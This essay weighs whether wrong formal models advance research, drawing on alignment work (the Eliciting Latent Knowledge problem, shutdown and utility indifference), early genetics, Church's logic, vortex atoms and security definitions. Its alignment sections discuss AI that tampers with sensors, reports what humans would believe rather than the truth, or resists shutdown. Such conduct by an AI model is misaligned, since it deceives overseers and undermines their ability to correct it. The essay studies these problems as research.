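These are good examples of what formal concepts can do, but they give little support to formalizing early and wrongly, because Cantor's definitions and Maxwell's equations worked. Maxwell had decades of Faraday's experiments to draw on, so he was formalizing intuitions that were already mostly correct. Soares's example from AI hardly involves mathematics. He wrote that conversations about the dangers of AI in 1998 went in circles, with people objecting, for instance, that one could just unplug it. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip all that by reading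 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is almost entirely prose.

MIRI's work on reasoning about mathematics is a better case. A sensible person who hasn't computed some distant digit of π gives it a 1 in 10 chance of being a 5. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a reasoner whose probabilities respect every logical consequence has to assign a probability of 0 or 1. MIRI's researchers developed one method that respects the logical relations a reasoner has discovered so far, and another that learns from patterns such as the frequency of digits. Soares thought neither was especially interesting alone. Surprisingly, the simple versions didn't fit together, and attempts to combine them led to a more general theory called logical induction.

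This does well on the three questions because the incompatibility is specific, the researchers found it by working with the algorithms, and it led to a better model. It is less clear that the better model answers a question about alignment. Soares himself wrote in 2018 that the case for seeing MIRI's results as deconfusion rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

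### Progress from a proposal that failed

In an email that Soares excerpted in his 2016 comments, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a wrong model can be progress. He wrote that Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference, meant to stop an AI from caring whether people switch it off, had "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress. Before it, he wrote, people joked that they wanted AIs to have an off switch but that holding the switch might be dangerous. Afterwards, anyone who knew the proposal and its failure could see that there was an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky expected researchers to solve it next for unlimited computing power, and only much later for real systems.

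Armstrong's proposal was surely progress compared with a joke. But the disputed claim is that people learn more from wrong models than from *careful* informal discussion, and Yudkowsky wasn't making that comparison. A careful person could have written, without equations, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that compensating it for a shutdown might give it a reason to cause one. It is hard to know whether anyone would have thought of the second point without a specific proposal to criticize.

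Yudkowsky also thought that much of the benefit came from getting more people past the joking stage, which didn't depend on complicated mathematics. He expected the core of the techniques that eventually work to fit into three paragraphs. When one of MIRI's own solutions involved a hard-looking proof, he took it as a sign that the researchers were still flailing.

### Shimi's claim and his caution

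In his 2022 defence of productive mistakes, Shimi argued that many failures could add up to progress if each revealed something different about the problem. He said that any one angle has diminishing returns, so a field does better with varied approaches than with ten copies of its cleverest researcher. Einstein, for example, was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but was better at noticing what physicists' existing knowledge implied.

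A commenter objected that histories of science are full of unpromising ideas that ended up solving *some* important problem, but alignment researchers have to solve a particular one. If a failed model of AI agents later proved useful in economics, a historian could fairly call it a productive mistake, even though it had done nothing for alignment. This is a good objection, and it applies to logical induction too.

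Shimi had already described a mistake of his own in 2021. Trained in theoretical computer science, he was used to problems with clear standards of proof, and he felt strongly drawn back to mathematics whenever an informal argument failed. He had hastily written a mathematical definition of goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal, and begun to study it without properly checking that it fitted the idea. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to consider what the concept was for, a view he later decided was wrong. The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the definition, and after their discussion led him to write an essay about the dangers of ad hoc definitions, Shimi was glad that at least something useful had come out of his mistake.

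However, Wentworth's criticism of Shimi's definition produced a lesson about how to write definitions, not a discovery about goals. Wentworth found the fault by comparing the definition with the idea, not through a derivation. The exchange still gives some support to the case for formalizing. Shimi observed that when an informal line of thought fails, its author often can't extract a clear reason for the failure, let alone one that would help anyone else. His definition at least gave Wentworth something definite to criticize.

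Wentworth advised starting from the uses of a concept, formalizing it separately for at least three uses that are as different as possible, and only then looking for a common definition. Shimi added that his warning was for people with his kind of background, and he encouraged researchers from philosophy and the social sciences to build more mathematical models.

### Counterexamples with little mathematics

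The method used by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, allows a rough test of how much the mathematics contributes. He alternated between proposing a way to train an AI and telling a concrete story in which that training produces an AI that deceives people or resists correction. The story didn't have to be likely. He added detail until it either contradicted something he knew or seemed plausible enough to count against the proposal, in which case he changed the proposal.

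*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a game between a builder and a breaker. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those plans involve tampering with the camera.

The builder proposes to train an extra part, called the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can be sure of the right answers only in easy cases, so the builder trains the reporter on those and hopes that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker then describes a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. In the easy cases the person is right, so this reporter gives the same answers as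 an honest one and gets the same training score. Their answers differ only when a thief has taken the diamond and the video still shows it, which is when people need the honest one.

This is a true counterexample, since the bad reporter passes the training without being honest. Finding it required a small formal model but no theorem. To work out what a reporter could read from the predictor, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They knew that a real system would be much messier. They defended the assumption by arguing that an AI could conceivably work this way, and that a training method meant for the worst case must still work if it does.

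The game also worked with people outside the centre. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* lists 197 entries and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The organizers grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One group of proposals penalized a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, a thief might put up a screen showing a film of the diamond, a little faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers before and after that point, while one that imitates human belief suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the penalty has to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed. A predictor might store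 its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" would then hugely change what its state represents while barely changing the state itself. An honest reporter's answers would jump too. Someone who has never studied the mathematics can follow this objection and try to answer it, so people can evidently pass on a precise problem without much formalism.

### Precision or formality

A claim is precise when other people can tell what would count against it. It is formal when they can also derive its consequences mathematically. Much of the deconfusion argument, including the advice to try writing the program and most of Yudkowsky's remark, supports only making claims precise. The contest is evidence that precise claims can draw many counterexamples without being formal.

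But the informal game left some disputes open. One proposal was to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer questions but couldn't work out what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center had a counterexample but wasn't sure that any computer could carry it out efficiently. It also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls. In 2021 a fellow researcher told Christiano that the method required a lot of intuition about which stories count, and doubted that they could use it themselves. Christiano could misjudge stories too. In one, an AI simulated the world in complete physical detail, including the computer running the simulation. He later realized that this was impossible, though a more complicated version of the story held up.

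A derivation can settle disputes of this kind if both sides accept the definitions. It can also cover cases that nobody has imagined. Each failure story defeats one proposal or a family of similar ones, and the builder can always come back with another. The bulldozer proof in the 2015 shutdown paper, by contrast, rules out every utility function that anyone might propose to meet the paper's two requirements. If all his proposals failed, Christiano hoped to combine the failure stories into a similarly general account of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case.

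## Wrong models in genetics, logic and physics

Alignment research is too young for anyone to know what its failed models will lead to. In older fields, a map of genes, a system of logic and a theory of atoms all turned out to be wrong, and historians know fairly well what came of each.

### A map with missing crossovers

Gregor Mendel found that the traits of his peas passed to the next generation independently of one another. In 1906 William Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett described an exception, a pair of traits that stayed together more often than expected by chance, but not always. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies at Columbia University, proposed an explanation in 1911. Genes sit on chromosomes, thread-like bodies that come in matching pairs. When a cell prepares to form eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of a pair wind around each other and sometimes exchange corresponding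 segments, which geneticists call crossing over. The farther apart two genes are, the more often an exchange happens between them and separates them.

Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant realized that breeding results could therefore measure the distance between genes. According to *Alfred Henry Sturtevant* (Lewis, 1976), he had the idea while talking to Morgan, went home, and spent most of the night drawing the first chromosome map instead of doing his homework. Two genes are one map unit apart if 1% of eggs or sperm carry a new combination of them. This percentage is their recombination frequency. If gene B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C should equal the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C, so the distances also show the order of the genes. In 1913 Sturtevant published a map of six genes on the fly's X chromosome.

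According to Wimsatt, the frequency for the outer two genes was sometimes a little lower than the sum of the other two frequencies. The shortfall was almost zero over short distances and grew with distance. Random counting errors would have produced excesses as well as shortfalls.

The cause was double crossovers. If the chromosomes exchange segments twice between A and C, the second exchange puts the two genes back on the same chromosome, and an observer who tracks only A and C counts no crossover. Suppose that A and B recombine in 20% of cases and that B and C independently recombine in 20%. A and C then recombine only if exactly one of the two events happens, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Adding the distances gives 0.40. The difference of 0.08 comes from the 4% of cases with two crossovers, which are included twice in the sum but which the observer misses.

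Sturtevant could detect double crossovers by also tracking a gene in the middle, and they were even rarer than this calculation implies. *Genetic Interference*, a later review, gives his figures for two neighbouring stretches of the X chromosome. Among eggs or sperm with no crossover in the second stretch, 1 in 69 had a crossover in the first, compared with only 1 in 441 among those with a crossover in the second. If crossovers were independent, the two figures would be about the same. One crossover evidently makes another nearby less likely, an effect that Hermann Muller, another member of Morgan's group, named interference. Muller looked for a mechanical explanation. One possibility was that chromosomes are too stiff to wind tightly around each other, which would keep crossovers apart.

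In 1919 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived a formula to replace simple addition:

$$R = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-2D})$$

*R* is the recombination frequency, and *D* is the average number of crossovers between the two genes, so *D* = 1 corresponds to 100 map units. Haldane assumed that crossovers happen at random and don't affect one another. *R* is then the probability of an odd number of crossovers, since an even number leaves the genes together. For *D* = 0.5, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three crossovers are about 61%, 30%, 8% and 1%. *R* is therefore about 0.32, where simple addition would give 0.5. *R* is close to *D* for short distances and levels off at 0.5 for very long ones. So two genes at opposite ends of a long chromosome pass to offspring as if they were on different chromosomes, which Wimsatt counts as a new prediction.

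Haldane's formula is also false, because it leaves out interference, but this omission has made it useful. Wimsatt compared it with Muller's data on real flies. The data begin to depart from simple addition at about 23 units, while Haldane's curve departs noticeably at about 5. The difference, 18 or 19 units, is a rough estimate of how far interference reaches. Geneticists still use the formula alongside ones that allow for interference. In *A third-generation microsatellite-based linkage map of the honey bee, Apis mellifera*, it gives a total map length of 42.9 (in units that average one crossover each), while a formula that assumes some interference gives 41.15. The true value is probably closer to 39, so interference in bees must be stronger than the second formula assumes. Geneticists have not fully explained interference. One of the models in *Crossover patterning in plants* attributes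 it to mechanical stress along the chromosome, which each crossover relieves nearby.

The 1913 map does well on all three questions. It exposed the assumption that at most one crossover separates two genes, and then the assumption that crossovers are independent. The mathematics was essential to the second discovery, because geneticists had to calculate how many double crossovers to expect before they could notice that there were too few. Later models used both results.

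But the progress came from the arithmetic and the fly breeding together. Sturtevant could count the offspring of a cross and compare them with a sum, and if the sum was wrong he could breed more flies. The more sophisticated mathematics contributed less at the time. Wimsatt found no sign that Morgan's group used Haldane's formula in the dispute that followed, and Sturtevant had discovered interference six years before Haldane published the formula. The map was also only mildly wrong, since genes do lie in a line on chromosomes, in the order Sturtevant gave.

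### Castle's wire model

William Castle of Harvard thought the shortfall was a sign of a deeper problem, and in 1919 he attacked the claim that genes lie in a line. He doubted that a complicated organic molecule would have a simple string-like form, and he objected that Morgan's group needed both double crossovers and interference to explain its data. He also noticed that three of the fly's four chromosome maps were more than 50 units long, although no two genes recombine more than 50% of the time.

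Castle instead took the recombination frequencies as the real distances. In the example with frequencies of 20, 20 and 32, three wires of those lengths can't lie along a line, but they form a triangle. Adding more genes gives more triangles, which together make a solid figure. Dunn (1965), in *William Ernest Castle*, recalls that Castle brought a three-dimensional wire model to a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences.

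Castle's model was precise enough for Muller to refute it with numbers. Muller took six genes from his own experiments and built the figure by Castle's rules, using the frequencies for nearest and next-nearest neighbours. In that figure, the two outermost genes had to be 49.3 apart, but Muller had observed a frequency of 41.6. Bending the figure to correct that distance made shorter distances too short, and adding dimensions couldn't help. Each of the several bent wires in Castle's own model was a wrong prediction. In *The evidence for the linear order of the genes*, Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges (1920) added that they could build the whole map from distances so short that no double crossovers appeared, and that Castle had ignored this proof.

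Castle had misunderstood map distance, which is a sum of short distances and so can exceed 50 even though no recombination frequency does. According to Garland Allen's biography, *Castle, William Ernest*, other biologists shared his confusion and learned from the replies, and the challenge forced Morgan's group to re-examine its assumptions. Castle eventually conceded and later made linear maps for small mammals. In the 1930s biologists discovered giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of flies, with bands visible under a microscope, which let them check the order of the genes directly. The maps had the order right, but their spacing did not match the spacing on the chromosomes because some parts of a chromosome cross over more readily than others, as Sturtevant had warned in 1913.

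Geneticists learned less from the wire model than from the map. No later model of the chromosome used any part of the wire model, though it did lead to a clearer account of what Morgan's group already believed.

Castle made another large mistake in those years, and it involved hardly any mathematics. He believed that selective breeding could change a gene itself. From 1907 to 1919 he and his colleagues bred about 50,000 black-and-white rats, some for more black and some for more white, and the pattern shifted in both directions. Then a test suggested by his student Sewall Wright showed that the gene for the pattern was unchanged and that other genes were modifying its effect. Castle's wife commented that he had recently spent a lot of time retracting what he had said in previous years, and he told a seminar that he agreed and considered it progress.

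So an informal mistake also led to a specific discovery, which geneticists used to explain traits that seem to blend. Correcting the mistake took twelve years, whereas Muller refuted the wire model within about one. Dunn points out that Castle's term "unit-character" could mean either a visible trait or whatever parents transmit to produce it, and using one word for both can easily lead someone to mistake a change in the trait for a change in the gene. Sharper definitions might have made some of the rat experiments unnecessary. But rats breed much more slowly than flies, and Muller already had the data he needed when Castle published, so the two cases aren't a fair comparison of formal and informal work.

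### The part of Church's logic that survived

In 1932 the Princeton logician Alonzo Church published a set of axioms that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics. Earlier attempts had run into paradoxes, such as Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Russell responded by sorting everything into levels, called types, and forbidding expressions that mixed them in the wrong way. Church wanted to do without types. He made functions the basic objects instead of sets, and weakened the law that every statement is either true or false.

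His system had two parts. The first was a set of rules for functions. The expression λ*x*.*x* + 3 stands for the function that adds 3, and applying it to 4 means replacing *x* with 4, which gives 7. Any expression could be applied to any expression, including itself. The second part contained symbols for logical ideas such as "implies" and "for all", with axioms governing them.

Church's students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser tried to develop arithmetic in this system. They could represent a number as an instruction to repeat something, so 3 is the function that applies any *f* three times. Addition is easy with such numbers, but subtracting 1 isn't, because there is no obvious way to apply *f* one time fewer. Kleene found a way to do it. The version that textbooks now give starts with the pair (0, 0) and repeatedly replaces (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, *b* + 1). Three repetitions give (0,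 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the first member of the last pair is 2. Kleene recalled in 1981 that Church had almost convinced himself that subtracting 1 couldn't be done.

The system's strength was its undoing. In 1935 Kleene and Rosser proved that it was inconsistent. In outline, the system could express enough about its own functions to list all those that it proved to give a number for every number. Call them *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, and define a new function *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. The system could prove that *g* always gives a number as well, so *g* has to be somewhere on the list, say at position *k*. Then

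$$f_k(k) = g(k) = f_k(k) + 1$$

which is impossible.

The logician Haskell Curry published a much shorter paradox for systems of this kind in 1942. Let *Y* be any statement, such as 0 = 1. Because expressions can be applied to themselves, we can write an expression *X* that the rules convert into "*X* implies *Y*".

1. *X* implies *X*, as every statement implies itself.
2. Converting the second *X* gives "*X* implies that *X* implies *Y*".
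3. Assuming *X* twice is no different from assuming it once, so *X* implies *Y*.
4. But "*X* implies *Y*" is just *X*, so *X* is true, and therefore *Y* is true.

The system can prove every statement this way, including the false ones.

Church and his students kept the rules for functions and dropped the logical symbols and their axioms, which left the lambda calculus. Its only statements are that one expression converts into another, so self-application causes no contradiction. An expression such as (λ*x*.*x x*)(λ*x*.*x x*) turns into itself forever. Similarly, working out *g*(*k*) now requires working out *g*(*k*) first, so the calculation never ends and produces no number that could lead to a contradiction. In 1936 Church and Rosser proved that an expression has at most one final value, whatever order one applies the rules in. The expressions for 2 and 3 therefore cannot be equal.

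The same year, Church proposed the lambda calculus as a definition of what a fixed procedure can calculate, and used it to prove that no procedure can decide which statements of ordinary logic are provable. Alan Turing independently reached the same result by defining calculation in terms of an imaginary machine, then showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. Programming language designers later borrowed heavily from Church's notation.

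This is the strongest of the three cases for formal work, at least on the first two questions. The contradiction is completely specific, and only a derivation could have found it. Kleene's subtraction also surprised Church, who was best placed to know what the system could do. The third question is harder because it depends on whether "better" means better for computing or better as a foundation for mathematics. Church had set out to provide a foundation, although he remarked in 1932 that the system might have uses other than as a logic.

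In 1940 Church returned to the original problem with a logic that combines the lambda notation with types, which forbid a function from being its own input. Some widely used proof-checking programs rely on descendants of this logic. So the failed system contributed to a better answer, but the crucial protection was Russell's idea, which Church had been trying to avoid. Curry's paradox uses both self-application and the rules for "implies", and giving up either one blocks it. Church gave up the rules for "implies" in 1936 and self-application in 1940. The proof didn't show which to give up, but because he had written down the two sets of rules separately, he could remove one and see what was left.

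### Atoms made of knots

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms were whirls in the ether, an invisible fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a closed ring of whirling fluid, something like a smoke ring, lasts forever if the fluid has no friction. Kelvin had recently watched Peter Guthrie Tait demonstrate smoke rings bouncing off each other in Edinburgh.

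The idea explained a surprising amount. It held that atoms are permanent because the rings are permanent, and that different elements exist because rings can be knotted in different ways. A knotted ring in such a fluid can never untie itself or turn into a different knot. Rings also vibrate, which might account for the particular colours of light that each element gives off. Maxwell praised the theory in 1875 because the fluid's laws of motion determined everything about the atom and left nothing to adjust. He also warned that the mathematical difficulties were enormous.

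If each element was a knot, physicists needed a list of knots. Tait began one by drawing knots flat and counting the places where the string crosses itself. Leaving aside mirror images and knots made by joining simpler ones, there is one knot with three crossings, one with four, two with five, three with six and seven with seven. Tait had reached seven crossings by 1877, and he later extended the list to ten with Thomas Kirkman and Charles Little. He had no way to prove that two knots were different, and in 1974 Kenneth Perko showed that two of the knots in Little's table were the same.

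Nobody managed to calculate the weight of an atom from its knot, or the colours of light it should emit. Kelvin could not prove that the rings were stable. Heat was also a problem, because giving a vortex ring more energy makes it larger and slower, whereas gas molecules move faster when heated. By the late 1890s Kelvin had given up the theory. The British physicist J. J. Thomson, who had written a prize-winning essay on vortex rings in 1882, discovered the electron in 1897 through experiments with electric currents in nearly empty glass tubes. Later models of the atom built on that discovery.

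Mathematicians kept studying the knots, and knot theory is now a substantial field that biologists use to work out how enzymes cut and rejoin DNA. But vortex atoms do badly on the three questions, which are about atoms. The theory's failure didn't show physicists which assumption to fix, and its most basic assumption, that the ether existed, was false. In Wimsatt's terms, it was a wrong-headed picture of nature, the kind from which he expected little. The most anyone can claim is that J. J. Thomson's 1904 model of the atom, which was also wrong, returned to the question of how many bodies can circulate stably in a ring, which he had studied in his essay on vortices.

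Kelvin's theory was at least as precise as Sturtevant's map. But anyone could add two of Sturtevant's distances and compare the sum with a count of flies, while the equations for a knotted vortex were too hard to solve for a number that a chemist could check. So the theory lasted about thirty years untested, and physicists always had another theorem about fluids or another knot to work on. It's hard to say how much this held back atomic physics, since physicists before 1897 may not have had the experiments they needed for a better theory. Thirty years would be far too long for alignment researchers who think they have only a few.

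### The failures nobody remembers

All three models are famous, so, like the story of Copernicus, they can't show how often wrong models help. If a hundred other logicians published inconsistent systems in the same decades and nothing came of them, hardly anyone would know.

This objection came up in a dispute about agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, done in the hope of making AI safe. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, described the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it concerns something in the real world but uses almost entirely mathematical methods. He couldn't think how experiments would be relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and in his view current AI models don't display what he wants to understand. He compared his field to the theory of computation, which people largely worked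 out by thinking.

A commenter whose name the site no longer shows replied that people hear only about the mathematics that later proved useful, and that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical application. For every simple set of rules that describes the world well, the commenter argued, countless equally elegant ones do not. The commenter added that computation might be unusual in having such a neat mathematical definition, so it was wrong to assume that agency would have one too.

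The commenter quoted an older exchange about the planets. Someone had imagined two groups of early astronomers, one that assumed planets follow a simple rule and guessed circles, and another that insisted nature was too messy for rules. The people who eventually got it right followed the first group's approach, although circles were wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that planets are an easy case. On questions such as what makes people happy or which startups succeed, he argued, the group that rejects simple rules can make progress by trying things, while the group that assumes them may spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. Ngo joined the 2025 discussion to say that he had since changed his mind dramatically and now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

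Another commenter, aysja, replied that the selection objection also applies to experiments, since most of them are forgotten. Nobody concludes that experiments are a waste of time. A low success rate also doesn't determine how valuable the successes are. aysja thought that concepts from philosophical and mathematical thinking, such as Galileo's instantaneous velocity and Turing's machines, accounted for a very large share of scientific progress.

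The first commenter still disagreed, arguing that science is working as it should when scientists discard a theory because an experiment contradicted it. On this view, the theories on aysja's list succeeded because scientists checked flawed early versions against observations, fixed some and discarded others. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that a theory is unsuited to its question, and the commenter claimed that theorizing without such experiments had always failed.

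That last claim is too strong. A derivation was enough to show that Church's system had failed, without any experiment. But logic is a special case, because a foundation for mathematics has to be consistent and a proof can establish that it isn't. Genetics supports the counter-reply. Sturtevant could calculate how many double crossovers to expect, but he could learn that there were fewer only by counting them in flies. Either a proof or an observation can show that a model of AI agents is wrong. The 2015 proof about shutdown and bulldozers exposed a conflict between requirements without any experiment, but no proof can establish whether a trained neural network has anything like a utility function.

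Aysja's reply shows that a low success rate alone doesn't discredit a method. It doesn't show that formal work is worthwhile, because aysja estimates the benefits from a list of remembered successes, and the objection was to relying on such lists. Forgotten experiments also differ somewhat from forgotten formalisms, because a well-designed experiment still rules something out when it goes badly, while an abandoned formalism may consist entirely of correct theorems that rule out nothing about the world.

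Even the comparison with computation was weaker than Altair had assumed. He had written that Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, the decision problem for logic, which Church had also solved, and that Turing's practical work on computers came later. So the theory of computation is a success for formal thinking, but partly of the same kind as the knot tables, since its greatest practical use is in something other than the problem it was meant to solve.

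Looking at the losing models in a single dispute is one way to reduce the selection effect. In the dispute over chromosomes, Richard Goldschmidt's model lost, as Castle's did. Goldschmidt suggested in 1917 that genes leave the chromosome to do their work in the cell and then return, each drawn to its place by a particular force. He thought two versions of the same gene have similar forces, so they occasionally swap places. Sturtevant pointed out that genes should then swap independently of their neighbours. The data instead showed whole stretches of neighbouring genes swapping together, as in Morgan's model. Calvin Bridges, also of Morgan's group, added that a gene that ends up in the wrong place 1% of the time should return to its own place 99% of the time in the next generation, which didn't happen. As far as Wimsatt could tell, nobody had derived Sturtevant's test before Goldschmidt proposed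 his model.

Both rejected models were therefore of some use, and Goldschmidt's led to a new test of the accepted one. But the sample is tiny and subject to selection. Historians know about these models because Morgan's group refuted them in print. It could do so because both models made claims about breeding that researchers could check with enough flies.

Altair agreed that theories about agents have to face some check of this kind. In his replies under *Agent foundations*, he said he hadn't meant to reject all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched it, and he planned to apply his theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years of work he didn't yet have a theory to check, and he wouldn't have been surprised to need a few more years. He added that even more work is discarded before it produces a theorem than after. If so, the selection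 effect is larger than the published record suggests, because most failures never reach print.

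## Wrong definitions of secure and private computer systems

Computer security is a closer comparison for alignment than genetics or physics, because security researchers try to define desirable properties, such as keeping a secret, so that they hold even when somebody is looking for a way around them. In alignment, the AI itself may look for a way around the definition. For example, the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button satisfies its designers' equation but defeats their purpose. A definition that covers every ordinary case can still fail badly if an attacker or an AI finds one case it misses.

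### Secrets on a shared computer

In the early 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Bell and LaPadula began a mathematical model of such a machine in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In their 1976 version, every file has a classification, every user or program has a clearance, and two main rules limit which files each user or program can read or write.

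- No reading up: a program can't read a file classified above its own clearance.
- No writing down: a program that is reading at one level can't write to a file at a lower level. Without this rule, a cleared user might unknowingly run a program that copies secret files into unclassified ones.

The machine is in a secure state if every access in progress obeys these rules and appears on a list of permissions. A system is secure if every state it passes through is secure. By the Basic Security Theorem, this holds exactly when the system starts in a secure state, no step grants access that breaks the rules, and every step withdraws any existing access that no longer obeys them.

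In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that the theorem was no reason to trust the model, though the model's advocates had cited it as one. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, he replaced the ban on writing down with roughly its opposite, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the new rules. The proof works for almost any condition on states, because the theorem establishes only that a system that starts out meeting the condition and never takes a step that breaks it will keep meeting it.

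McLean's better-known counterexample, which he circulated in 1986, is System Z. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean 1987) describes a system with only one kind of step. When anyone asks for access to any file, the system lowers every user and every file to the lowest level, adds the permission to its list and grants the request. If a visitor with no clearance asks to read a top-secret war plan, the plan becomes unclassified and the visitor reads it. The visitor has not read a file above their own level, because every user and file is now at the same level. Every state is secure, so the system is secure by definition, even though it grants anyone access to any file.

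The hidden assumption, which security researchers call tranquility, is that classifications stay fixed. Some defenders replied that the model had always included it. McLean pointed out that the 1976 text doesn't mention tranquility and that one of its example rules violates it. He thought this was understandable, because a system that could never reclassify a file would be impractical. But Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, noted that the 1973 report had included the assumption, so System Z exposed a premise that the model's creators had once written down and later left out.

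Bell didn't accept that System Z revealed a flaw. He and LaPadula had defined "security" as obedience to their rules and had never claimed to capture everything people mean by the word. He also gave a case in which engineers might want System Z's step. Soldiers who carry a computer near enemy lines need a way to destroy its secrets before capture, so the machine overwrites all its files and then marks them unclassified. But this example supports McLean more than Bell, because the relabelling is harmless only if the machine overwrites the files first, and Bell acknowledged that the model doesn't show the overwriting. Someone who has only the model can't distinguish the soldiers' computer from one that marks its files unclassified while the secrets are still in them.

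To deal with the gap, Bell later suggested a weaker form of tranquility, in which a file's level changes only when an authorized user or program requests it. McLean put conditions on steps as well as states, so that no single step could both change a level and grant access. These conditions exclude System Z, but McLean admitted that they were still too lax, because a system could lower a file's level while nobody was using it and grant access in the next step. In *The Algebra of Security*, McLean (1988) then developed a general framework for models in which levels can change.

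Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, proposed a more thorough test, which requires that each user of a shared machine see only what a private machine could have shown them. System Z fails this test because the visitor's private machine would contain no war plan. But Rushby published the test four years before McLean described System Z, so researchers can't have learned it from that failure.

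It is also unclear how much credit the mathematics deserves. McLean formally defined security twice, once through states and once through steps, and checked whether the definitions agreed. System Z meets one definition but not the other. But anyone can understand System Z without symbols, and a sceptical reader of the rules could have thought of it. The formal definition mainly made the objection hard to evade. If Bell and LaPadula had written only that a computer should protect its secrets, nobody could have shown that System Z met their standard.

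According to McLean, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers all but required a model of this type, and stated that the rule against writing down was enough to stop malicious programs from leaking information. System Z shows that the rule is not enough. In *The specification and modeling of computer security*, McLean (1990) still called the model the backbone of the official US evaluation process. He had also complained in 1985 that people expected every new definition of security to come with its own version of the Basic Security Theorem. He thought those proofs were a waste of time and that the theorem had distracted researchers from asking whether their definitions were any good. This is fairly direct evidence that correct proofs can keep researchers busy with the wrong object.

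### Hidden among three others

Hospitals and schools often want to publish records without revealing whom they describe. Deleting names isn't enough. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) reports that 44% of people in the 2010 US census were unique given only their census block, age and sex. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a standard called *k*-anonymity. A table meets this standard if every record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might already know. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, for example by replacing an age of 34 with "30–39".

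This table is 4-anonymous if outsiders know only people's postcodes and ages:

| Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 021xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 021xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 021xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 021xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 022xx | 40–49 | Flu |
| 022xx | 40–49 | Asthma |
| 022xx | 40–49 | Cancer |
| 022xx | 40–49 | Flu |

Maria is 34, lives in postcode 02139 and went to this hospital. A neighbour who knows this can't tell which of the four matching records is hers, but all four patients have cancer, so the neighbour learns that she does too. Meeting the definition hides which record is Maria's but doesn't hide her diagnosis, which is what she cares about.

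In *ℓ-Diversity* (2006), Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues proposed fixing this by requiring at least ℓ well-represented diagnoses in every group. They hadn't discovered the problem through the formalism, since they called it a known problem in a journal version of the paper. They also pointed out that outsiders may have other information. For example, a coworker who knows that Tom, in the second group, has had neither flu nor asthma can conclude that he has cancer.

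A year later, *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) gave counterexamples to the repair. If the members of a group each have a gastric ulcer, gastritis or stomach cancer, the group contains three different diagnoses, but an outsider still learns that every member has a stomach disease. And if 1% of all patients carry a virus, a group in which half carry it is diverse, yet it raises an outsider's estimate for each member from 1% to 50%. Li and colleagues therefore required the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within some distance *t* of the mix in the whole table.

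Cohen found a weakness that all three definitions share. If a publisher cautiously assumes that outsiders might know any attribute, including the diagnosis, the two later definitions reduce to *k*-anonymity and the earlier attacks stop working. But if software that hides no more than it has to gives the age in two matching records as "young or old", one person must be young and the other old. If both were in the same age group, the software would have printed that group.

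Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, an attacker can use this sort of reasoning to recover hidden details in a fixed share of all the records, with near certainty. The attacker needs to know roughly how the data are distributed, but nothing about any individual. The practical danger is uncertain, because Cohen had not tried the attack on real anonymization software and knew of no package that guarantees to hide only the minimum. The proof also uses specially constructed data, but Cohen argued that even a contrived counterexample proves that the method's safety depends on an assumption about the data that nobody had noticed.

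The repairs didn't fix this because, like the original, they are conditions on the finished table. Cohen's attacker also reasons about how the publisher produced the table, so adding another condition on its groups, as researchers had done twice, doesn't address the attack.

### A goal that no useful database can meet

The statistician Tore Dalenius had set a more ambitious goal in 1977. He wanted access to a statistical database to reveal nothing about any individual that people couldn't learn without it. Cryptographers adopted a similar standard for encryption five years later, and encryption can meet it. But Dwork's *Differential Privacy* proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal.

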